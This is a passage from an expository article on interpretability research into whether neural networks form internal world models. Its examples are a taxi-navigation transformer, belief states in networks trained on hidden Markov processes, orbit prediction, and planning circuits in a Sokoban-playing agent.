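A map of legal turns isn't enough to get a taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues grouped rides by the compass bearing from the current intersection to the destination, averaged the model's activations in each group, and found a plane in activation space where the angle gives the bearing. Half of the bearings read from this plane were within 18.1 degrees of the true bearing. When they set the angle to a bearing they chose, the taxi headed roughly that way over the next 12 moves.

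With this plane removed, more than 99% of the taxi's moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane made no difference. The network therefore keeps information about which moves are legal partly separate from information about how to reach the destination.

The network could do all this without planning a route, by favouring whichever legal turn at each corner points closest to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues also found a direction that controls how much the taxi wanders. Changing the activations along it shortened successful routes from 3.72 times the shortest possible length to 1.26 times. That is impressive for a network trained only on random walks, but heading for the destination at each corner also gives fairly short routes in a city built largely as a grid. The researchers did not look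 for encodings of intersections several moves ahead or for comparisons between alternative routes, so their experiments provide no evidence of simulation before the output.

### How the network loses its place

If the network has a good map and uses it, something else must cause its impossible turns. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to superposition. The 4,516 intersection directions lie mostly within 244 of the layer's 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from the nearest other one, so an activation that encodes that intersection also gives a reading about two-thirds as strong for the intersection with the nearest direction.

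Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, a pattern Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If the network confuses two of these intersections, its next turn will probably still be legal. It can then recover, because it works out its position mainly from the positions it encoded over the last several moves. In rides of about 30 moves, the researchers' accuracy at reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% when they erased the position information from all earlier moves. When they kept the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%.

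The network starts to fail on long rides. In the random-walk training data, the destination is typically 9 moves from the origin, but in the pairs used for the reconstructed map it is typically 32. The network's routes also wander, like those in its training data, so the taxi is sometimes still far from the destination after many moves. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the rides in the map test. They account for 57.4% of the rides that end in an illegal turn. In these states the signal for the taxi's current position is much weaker, while noise in the encoded position increases with the number of moves.

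The arithmetic of a single slip shows why a weak signal matters. Let s be the activation's strength along the direction for the true intersection, and let c be the cosine of the angle between this direction and that of a wrong intersection. Because the two overlap, the wrong intersection gets a reading of cs even without noise. If noise adds n to that reading, the wrong intersection wins when

cs + n > s, or n > (1 − c)s.

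In one common kind of failure, the median signal is 244 and the median cosine is 0.38. The reading for the true intersection is therefore 244, and the reading for the wrong one is about 93 from overlap alone. Noise must add the other 151 for the wrong reading to match the true one. If the signal were 509, the strength to which Beckmann and colleagues restore it in their repairs, noise would have to add about 316.

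Suppose the destination lies to the north, the true intersection has exits only to the east and south, and the wrong one has exits to the north, east and west. (These exits are invented, but in these failures the two intersections typically share only about a third of their legal moves.) Once the wrong intersection has the higher reading, the network favours its exits. The compass favours north, so the network outputs "north", although no street leads north from the true intersection.

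A milder slip typically has a signal of 360 and a cosine of 0.65. Noise of only 126 is then enough to cause the slip, but the wrong intersection usually has the same exits as the true one, so the turn remains legal.

Slips like the one to the north account for about 25% of the illegal turns. In another 24%, the true intersection still has the highest reading, but other intersections are also active and push the network towards their exits. In 29%, the position code is so corrupted that the intersection with the highest reading hardly resembles the true one. Another 16% occur late in rides when a signal to give up and stop is active and the activations have grown unusually large.

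Beckmann and colleagues tested this account with interventions. In states where the network represented its position correctly, weakening the signal and adding noise produced illegal turns. In slips like the worked example, removing the wrong intersection's activation cut the probability of an illegal turn by 55%, restoring the true signal cut it by 56%, and clearing the noise cut it by 80%. Random edits of the same size served as controls. The causes of the weak signal are less certain. Moving only the destination farther away usually weakened it, and the researchers don't know what purpose this serves.

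### What the failed tests measured

The same problem affects the other two tests. The harsher detours keep pushing the taxi away from its destination, so the rides become long and unusual. A single forced turn did not disturb the encoded position more than a turn the network had chosen itself.

In the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues read the network's position at the end of both routes, before any continuation. It was correct in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. They then kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 98.3% for destinations up to four moves away and 16.7% for destinations more than 60 moves away, although the position at the end of both routes was still almost always correct. The low score therefore seems to come mostly from errors further along the continuation, rather than from a failure to recognise that the two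 routes have met. A result in Vafa and colleagues' appendix fits this explanation, since the random-walk network scored 100% when they tested only the next turn.

Errors in tracking position may also explain why the mislabelled routes produced a cleaner map than the network's routes did. Mislabelling one turn leaves the rest of the route consistent with the real streets. A network that has lost track of its position can make several related errors in a row, which would distort a reconstructed map much more. The control rules out isolated slips as the cause of the distortion, but the network could still have a good map and track its position unreliably.

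### A good map, used unreliably

Vafa and colleagues judge whether a network has recovered a world model by its outputs. It must accept every legal continuation and no illegal one. The random-walk network fails this standard, and the later analysis confirms that failure. On long rides like those used to reconstruct the map, the network made an illegal turn 8.5% of the time and reached its destination 81% of the time. In the harsher detour test, it made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides. These errors would give anyone using its directions good reason to worry, whatever its activations contain.

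The evidence against the original paper challenges its inference from bad routes to a bad internal map. The network encodes intersections accurately, and editing those encodings changes its turns as predicted, so it has a state model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it. An incoherent map drawn from the network's outputs can't show whether the fault is in its internal map or in how it uses that map.

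Interference doesn't explain every failure, however. In their broadest repair, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move.

| Test of the random-walk network | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Harsher detours, destination reached | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 52.4% | 69.1% |

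The repair prevented about two-thirds of the illegal long rides but only about a quarter of the detour failures, even though the researchers supplied the right position throughout. Adding the position at a single layer may be too weak to correct all the noise. Some of the remaining failures could also have unidentified causes.

The finding of a faithful map also does not extend to the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues' probes found the correct next intersection for only 23.5% of moves in one of these networks and 12.2% in the other, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk network. In each, the intersection directions gave the right set of legal turns for about a fifth of intersections. Although both networks had a working compass, Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks largely right for them, in both their internal representations and their outputs.

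The later analysis also supports the original warning about legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through training. After 10,000 updates, its intersection directions already gave the correct set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections, but only 48.5% of long rides avoided an illegal turn. By the end of training, 95% did. The compression score can also mislead, because the network can predict the same wrong continuations for two routes. Early in training, the score was 40.4% even though fewer than 2% of long rides stayed on real streets.

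Beckmann and colleagues' paper is only weeks old, and no reply from Vafa and colleagues or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Separate work suggests that longer training and a different objective reduce the failures. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of the original network's one. When random detours replaced 75% of the turns, a network with ordinary training produced valid routes 85% of the time. A second network, also trained to predict its own next internal state from the present one and the next turn, did so 95% of the time, and the false streets in its reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local. Beckmann and colleagues found that this second network misidentified its position on 0.24% of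 moves during long rides, compared with 1.52% for the original.

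## Models trained on hidden-state processes and planetary orbits

Researchers studying Othello and Manhattan looked for a board and a street map because people describe those worlds that way. For simpler data, researchers can calculate beforehand what an ideal predictor must track, then check whether a trained network tracks it too. They have done this with strings of symbols from processes whose state is hidden, and with the orbits of planets. Networks have mostly matched the theory for hidden states, but a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly failed to apply Newton's law of gravity.

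### Tracking a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between a few states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. Suppose the process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits an "x" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits a "y". The observer can't know the state but can assign a probability to each one. These probabilities make up the belief state.

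Take an observer who gives state A a probability of 0.5 and then sees an x. An x is more likely in A, so by Bayes's rule the probability of A rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727.

The process may then switch states, so for the next step the probability is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682. Another x would raise it to 0.781, and a y would lower it to 0.404. For any number of states, a single formula covers both parts of the update:

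η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the row of probabilities, and the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process emits x and moves from state i to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the values in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

When a process has three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The points an observer can reach form a pattern that depends only on the process. For a process called Mess3, the pattern is a fractal, with similar shapes at smaller and smaller scales.

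Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final activations to the correct belief states, and the mapped activations formed the fractal. The fractal became sharper during training, and it remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure could not have produced the fractal by itself.

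Experiments on Mess3 can't show, however, that the network tracks anything beyond the next symbol. In the two-state example, the probability that the next symbol is x equals 0.3 + 0.5b, where b is the probability of state A, so each probability can be calculated from the other. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are also linearly equivalent in Mess3. A network that predicts Mess3 well therefore outputs the belief state in another form, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition would not count such a model as emergent.

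RRXOR, the other process that Shai and colleagues used, is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. If an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun, its first bit doesn't help them predict the second. But it does tell them how the second and third bits are related: they will match if the first bit is 0 and differ if it is 1. A predictor that didn't retain the first bit would do no worse on the second bit but much worse on the third.

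RRXOR has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers compared distances between the network's representations with distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not yet need for predicting the next bit. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so the network may never represent the whole belief state in a single layer.

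A transformer doesn't have to encode beliefs this way. A recurrent network carries all its memory forward in one state, which provably must contain everything relevant to the future for the network to predict as well as possible. A transformer can instead reread the earlier symbols at every step, and one with hand-set weights solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear code for the beliefs. The linear code is therefore an empirical finding about training. In 2024, Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes's rule.

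### How attention replaces step-by-step updating

Bayes's rule computes each belief from the previous one, whereas attention reads all earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 handle this difference. They found that attention adds up the changes that each earlier symbol would have made on its own, giving less weight to older symbols. In one network, the weight was multiplied by 0.55 for each step back, the same factor by which the correlation between that process's current and earlier states shrinks per step.

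In the two-state example, this method overestimates the probability of A after repeated x's. A single x raises the probability by 0.182, from 0.5 to 0.682. An x one step earlier contributes 0.8 times as much, or 0.145, because the process may have switched states since. Adding both gives 0.827 after two x's, but the correct value is 0.781. After four x's the sum is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The activations after attention form a fractal of the kind these sums produce, and the rest of the layer reshapes it into something close to the correct one. So the network encodes how the hidden state tends to change and uses this to combine the evidence in parallel.

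### Larger models and other processes

A realistic world has far too many states for a network to store a separate probability for each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks save space by splitting the world into parts. They ran five independent three-state processes at once and merged their outputs into one of 432 symbols, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Tracking the probability of every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and wider networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. When the researchers linked the processes so that tracking them separately lost some information, the network still learned separate beliefs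 first and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that respond to each other.

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on these processes. They gave each language model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, and repeated this for 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear probes could read the belief states, with the best layer reaching an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the language model and the process. They also edited the activations along the probes' directions. Inserting a suitable belief left predictions about as good, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse. This is good evidence that the output depends on the encoded belief.

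However, the models did not make full use of it. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, even though the model's activations contained enough information to do better.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves the test closer to ordinary language. A hidden variable with eight states steered a language model as it wrote the training text. The paper reports that a second model, trained only on this text, encoded the probabilities of the eight states linearly. But the probe's R² was only about 0.08 lower on a control model that had seen the same states without learning how one leads to the next. So most of what the probe read was probably evidence in the recent text about the current state, and only a small part came from knowledge of how the states change.

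Evidence from poker is weaker. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-sized network on more than two million simulated hands of Texas hold'em. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe did so about 98% of the time. The rank follows from cards that appear in the text, so the nonlinear probe could be computing it from those cards, especially since its accuracy was highest in the early layers. Estimating a player's chance of winning also requires accounting for hidden cards. A nonlinear probe's predictions of this chance had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual values, which corresponds to about a third of their variation. The main experiments did not include interventions, and the chance of winning is a single number, which contains far less information than a full belief about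 the opponents' cards.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers to predict a walker's next step on a grid from up to eight earlier steps. The walker takes 20 random steps and has to finish at a fixed point, so the best prediction depends only on its hidden position and the time left. In the trained networks, attention averages the moves so far. For example, "right, right, up, left" averages to a quarter of a step right and a quarter of a step up. This average and a code for the time explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at that stage. In one version of the grid, obstacles were placed so that three positions allowed the same next steps but led to different futures, and the network represented those positions differently.

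As in the corridor without walls, though, the position is a simple sum of the moves, so it doesn't count as a learned world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense. A comparison with 60 recurrent networks that predicted the walks equally well is more informative. Their activations also contained the position, but mixed with other information instead of at a separate stage. Networks that make the same predictions can therefore represent the same information differently.

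### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step from description to explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that simply repeats the last position.

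The inductive bias probe tests for a world model by examining how the network learns new tasks. In a corridor, for example, each cell is randomly labelled 0 or 1, and the network is trained further on 100 histories that carry the label of their final cell. If the network groups histories by cell, it should give the same label to any two new histories that end in the same cell. It should also not keep giving matching labels to histories that end in different cells over many random labellings.

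Vafa and colleagues ran this test on a corridor of five cells. Their transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal. But on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating the same cell alike and 0.68 for telling different cells apart. A recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, and it was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same moves.

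The Othello scores don't contradict the experiments in which researchers flipped encoded discs. A network can use the whole board to predict moves and still rely on a coarser grouping when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The same study also found that learning to predict moves first helped a transformer learn to identify which colour had more discs. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without that earlier training.

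For orbits, they trained 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples labelled by a simple function of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also trained the network to predict force directly, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

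They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the predictions came instead from a simple method with access to the true state, the program found Newton's law every time. The network could not have worked out a light planet's mass from its path alone, because the mass has almost no effect on the orbit. But the training data included two force values from each test system, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. The strange formulas are therefore good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they are no evidence that the network contains five other laws, because a search program will fit some formula to any set of errors.

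### Changing the training so that force appears

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the network's design and training. The original network's trainers had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, instead of entering coordinates as numbers. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as two distant ones. A linear probe on the learned code for each bin recovered the coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances, and so can't compute force. But later layers may hold a better map, since the network predicts positions almost perfectly.

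In small experiments, using fewer bins helped most. Liu and colleagues gave their own orbit networks the coordinates as plain numbers. This removes the problem, but it lets small errors accumulate when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors.

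Even then, a network encoded force precisely only when its input contained just the last two positions, rather than the last 100.

| What a linear probe reads | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long history, the network fits an ellipse to the planet's path, as Kepler did. With two positions it has too little of the path to fit, and Newton's law offers a way to predict from what is left. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

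rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is the acceleration due to the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it.

This formula also makes the result less surprising. If a network has the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one, the acceleration can be approximated from the three positions by subtraction, so the probe may succeed partly by reading the prediction. The task was also easier than the original one. Every planet in this data orbited the same sun, whereas the suns in Vafa and colleagues' data varied tenfold in mass. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not the mass of an unfamiliar sun, so a network that used only two positions could not have solved the original task. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so they did not show that the network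 would use force when learning something new, which the earlier study had tested.

### Why the theory fits hidden states better

In the theory of hidden-state processes, an ideal predictor distinguishes any two histories that call for different beliefs, because they eventually lead to different predictions. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours networks that also distinguish them. For orbits, an ideal predictor needs the information in the planet's position, its velocity and the sun's mass, but it need not encode this information in the form Newton's law uses. For a known sun, an ellipse together with the planet's place and direction of travel on it contains the same information as a position and a velocity. Force is useful to physicists because it also explains tides and falling apples, but a network trained only on ellipses does not benefit from this generality. Liu and colleagues'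 long-memory networks, which encoded ellipses, made smaller errors than those that encoded force.

A network can therefore appear to lack a world model because a researcher has tested for the wrong variables, as with "black" and "mine" in Othello. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a model that the researcher specifies. Their results show that the network did not generalise in terms of Newtonian quantities, but leave open whether it used ellipses, which Liu and colleagues found in their own, simpler networks. The unstable formulas suggest something less orderly, though as with the taxi network, different training might have produced a cleaner model from the same kind of data.

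### Tracking, fitting and simulating

Updating a belief resembles simulation in that the network uses the rule by which the hidden state changes, but it applies the rule to symbols that have already arrived. A belief of 0.682 determines the probability of every possible future string of x's and y's, but these experiments don't show that a network works through any of those strings before it predicts the next symbol. The processes also run by themselves, so there are no actions whose effects a network could compare.

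Fitting a curve is further from simulation than computing force is. A network that has fitted the ellipse can use geometry to find the planet's position a year from now, without computing the months in between. In Andreas's terms, such a network is like an orrery. If a second star passed by, the ellipse would no longer describe the orbit. A network that computes force could in principle add the new star's pull, but Liu and colleagues did not test this, and they describe the idea that such a network would perform better in unfamiliar situations as speculation.

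The two-position network comes closest to a transition model, because it computes the planet's next position from its current position and motion. But it computes only one step at a time. To produce a longer orbit, a loop outside the network has to run it repeatedly, as happens when Othello-GPT writes out a game.

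## A Sokoban-playing agent that forms plans

The planet networks needed a loop outside the network to follow an orbit for more than one step. An agent called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) has an internal loop that updates its memory three times before every move. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC in 2019 and trained it on the puzzle game Sokoban, where it behaved as though it planned its moves in advance. Other researchers have since trained their own copies and looked inside them for plans.

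### A game of irreversible pushes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free, and the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck permanently, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Other mistakes are harder to see. If the player pushes a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor while another box is still at the far end, the level can no longer be solved, even though the player can still move.

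The levels in these studies have 64 playable squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target and gains 10 for finishing the level. Unlike Othello-GPT, which had to predict random moves, the agent can benefit from looking ahead, because a push that earns a point now can make the level impossible to finish.

DRC is a model-free agent, unlike agents such as MuZero, which search with a learned model. It has three layers, and each layer's memory contains 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. DRC runs through the three layers three times before each move, for nine rounds of computation, and its memory carries over to the next move.

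### Three conditions for planning

Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent has an explicit world model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, needed a definition that could also apply to DRC. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

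They guessed that a plan in DRC would consist of facts about single squares, and probed for two of them:

- *Agent approach direction*: from which side the agent will next enter this square, if it ever does.
- *Box push direction*: which way the agent will next push a box off this square, if it ever does.

Each has five possible values: the four directions and "never". If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right, the box push direction is "right" for the box's present square and the next one, and "never" for the square where the box stops. The researchers could label a square only after watching the agent finish the level.

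Each of their linear probes reads the 32 numbers at one square and chooses among five values, so it has only 160 parameters. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four directions and, for the memory probes, across all three layers. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
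|---|---|---|
| Memory at the square | 0.72–0.84 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Raw board at the square | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Memory at the square and its eight neighbours | 0.85–0.87 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Raw board at the same nine squares | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

The raw-board probes are weak baselines, since they take at most nine squares as input, while the network's memory at a square can hold information from the whole board. But a probe with 160 parameters is too small to compute a route through a puzzle, so the network must have done most of that computation and stored the result at the relevant square.

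Accurate probes don't show that the agent plans, because a network with fixed habits would also push boxes in predictable directions, and its memory might reflect those habits. Better evidence comes from how the predictions arise and what happens when someone changes them.

### Routes that grow and change

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every pass and drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes grew over several passes. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target until they met a box, and several could grow during the same pass. The researchers compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends.

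Some early routes were impossible, and the network replaced them. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down into a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few passes later, they led it along a longer route. In other levels, two boxes first had routes to the same target, and the network then rerouted one of them to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a finished route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route changed in three of the five examples they show. Routes formed even when they removed the agent from the board, although some later vanished for no known reason.

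These are selected examples from levels the researchers designed to make routes easy to see. They fit the second condition, evaluation by consequences, but a picture of a possible route replacing an impossible one doesn't show why the network dropped the impossible route.

### What extra time does

If routes take several passes to form, more passes before the first move should improve them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) held their own DRC agent still for six steps at the start of each level, and it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The benefit was greatest on levels with long solutions or where the agent would otherwise have pushed a box onto a target too early.

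The agent also seems to have learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, even though every step lowers its score. When the researchers made it stand still for as long as the circle would have taken, it followed the path it had originally taken after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of cases.

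A benefit from extra time is, by itself, modest evidence for planning, because any rule of thumb that takes several passes to compute would benefit too. Bush and colleagues designed a more specific test. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the entrance. If the agent discovers this by extending a path back from the far end, it should need more time for longer corridors. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half the levels with corridors of 2 squares, two extra steps for 10 squares and three for 14. The probes showed a path growing back along the corridor during these steps, and the predicted first push changed when the path reached the entrance.

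The 2024 study also found that the extra time the network needed for a level did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. A\* examines positions one after another. The network may instead extend all its routes at once, in which case the time it needs should depend more on the length of the routes.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues added the probes' directions to its memory, much as researchers did with the encoded discs in Othello-GPT. Adding the direction for "never" at a square, for example, marks that square as one the agent won't use.

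The researchers designed levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and others in which it could push one box along a short or long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers marked every square of the short route "never" at each step, and marked the start of the long route with the direction leading into it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

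| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results for the random directions varied widely, so the smaller gaps should be treated with some caution. Marking a whole route "never" is also a strong edit, much like building a wall across it, and the interventions succeeded less often when the researchers left that part out, particularly for the agent's own path. But they supplied only the beginning of the long route. The network had to produce the rest, and the plan decoded afterwards showed the long route.

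A smaller edit links the agent's plans to its thinking time. On 200 levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, the agent solved none without extra thinking time and the vast majority with it. The researchers then gave it no extra time but added one direction to the network's activations at the corridor entrance, the direction that represents "the agent will enter here". This edit was highly successful at the second layer. Extra time therefore seems to help on these levels because the network uses it to form that representation at the entrance.

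In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found weaker evidence that the agent's represented path affects its moves. They edited the agent's memory to try to change single moves during ordinary play, and counted an edit as successful if the agent followed at least one of the three alternative directions. Edits to box directions succeeded 77.8% of the time, and edits to agent directions only 20.7%. These results are consistent with Bush and colleagues' if the agent's path matters mainly when it is walking without a box, as it was in the levels they designed. The agent also did not follow edits that directed it to push a box against a wall from which the box could never reach a target.

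The 2024 paper called its evidence that the agent forms a plan conclusive. It also concluded, mainly from the agent's behaviour, that the agent very probably searches, though it might instead be using rules of thumb that take several steps to compute. The probes added very little to the case for search, because they had revealed neither several plans in the memory at the same time nor anything that could choose between them.

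### Path channels and the weights between them

The follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found both. The researchers read the weights of the network from the 2024 study. Each of the 32 numbers per square forms a channel, a map of the board with one value for each square, and the three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers could read routes directly from individual channels, without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

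The researchers classed 59 channels as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Some store moves due within about ten steps and others store later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square. To test the classification, they erased what channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the stored values of all path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing those of the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing those of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

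The weights that build the routes are small grids called kernels, which determine how much each neighbouring square adds to a channel's value. For squares x along one row, a simplified rule for the "box right" channel R is

R′(x) = R(x) + f R(x − 1) + b R(x + 1) − s(x).

The term with f extends a route forward, because a push to the right from x − 1 puts the box on x, where the next push can start. The term with b extends a route backward, because a box on x + 1 could have come from x. The term s(x) is a stop signal, which is large at walls, at targets and just behind boxes. The real network's layers multiply and squash these contributions as well as adding them. Other kernels connect different directions and let a route turn, but they are weaker, so routes usually run straight until something blocks them.

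If a route runs into a wall, the stop signal makes its last value negative. The same kernels then pass the negative value back along the route and erase the route, so another can replace it. The researchers tested this by turning these negative values positive. In one level, the network then drew its route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure 85.1% of the time in channels for later moves, but only 48.9% in channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other functions.

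When two directions compete for the same square, a winner-takes-all step selects one. Each direction's channel strengthens itself and weakens the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains.

### The mechanism on a small board

A board has five columns, A to E from left to right, and five rows, 1 to 5 from top to bottom, with walls all around. The agent is on A1, the box on B2 and the target on D4. The box needs two pushes down and two to the right, and the agent can do either pair first. Only the "box down" and "box right" channels matter here.

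| Stage | Active squares in "box down" | Active squares in "box right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B2, D3 | B2, C4 |
| After one extension | B2, B3, D2, D3 | B2, C2, B4, C4 |
| After winner-takes-all | B2, B3 | B4, C4 |

At the start, the kernels that read the board mark both possible pushes from the box's square. They also mark D3 and C4, where a push down or right, respectively, would put the box on the target. Then every route grows by one square. "Down" spreads forward from B2 to B3 and backward from D3 to D2, while "right" spreads forward from B2 to C2 and backward from C4 to B4. The stop signals cancel the marks that the kernels would otherwise make on the target and on A2 and B1, behind the box.

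Both routes are now complete. In one, the box moves down from B2 and B3, then right from B4 and C4. In the other, it moves right from B2 and C2, then down from D2 and D3. Both routes have four pushes, but a single extension was enough to join the two ends of each because they grew from both ends.

The box can't leave B2 in two directions at once. In an invented example, "down" starts with a value of 0.50 there and "right" with 0.48, and in every round each value is replaced by 1.5 times itself minus half the other. The values become 0.51 and 0.47, and the gap doubles each round. After five rounds they are 0.81 and 0.17, and after a sixth "right" would be below zero. The rest of the route that goes right then loses its support and fades. Taufeeque and colleagues found this competition in the real network on a similar board, where the weights slightly favored "down" and it prevailed within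 the first few steps. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

If there were a wall on D3, "down" would become negative on D3, and the backward kernel would pass the negative value to D2 and then back along the route through C2 to B2. Only the route that starts with "down" would remain.

To push the box down from B2, the agent must first get behind it, on B1. The agent's own channels therefore copy the planned push, shifted by one square. Other kernels fill in the path from A1 to B1. A final group of channels picks out the move on the agent's current square, here "right", and passes it to the output. Editing the last channels in this chain changed the agent's next move as intended 99.7% of the time.

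### Simulation or a cheaper substitute

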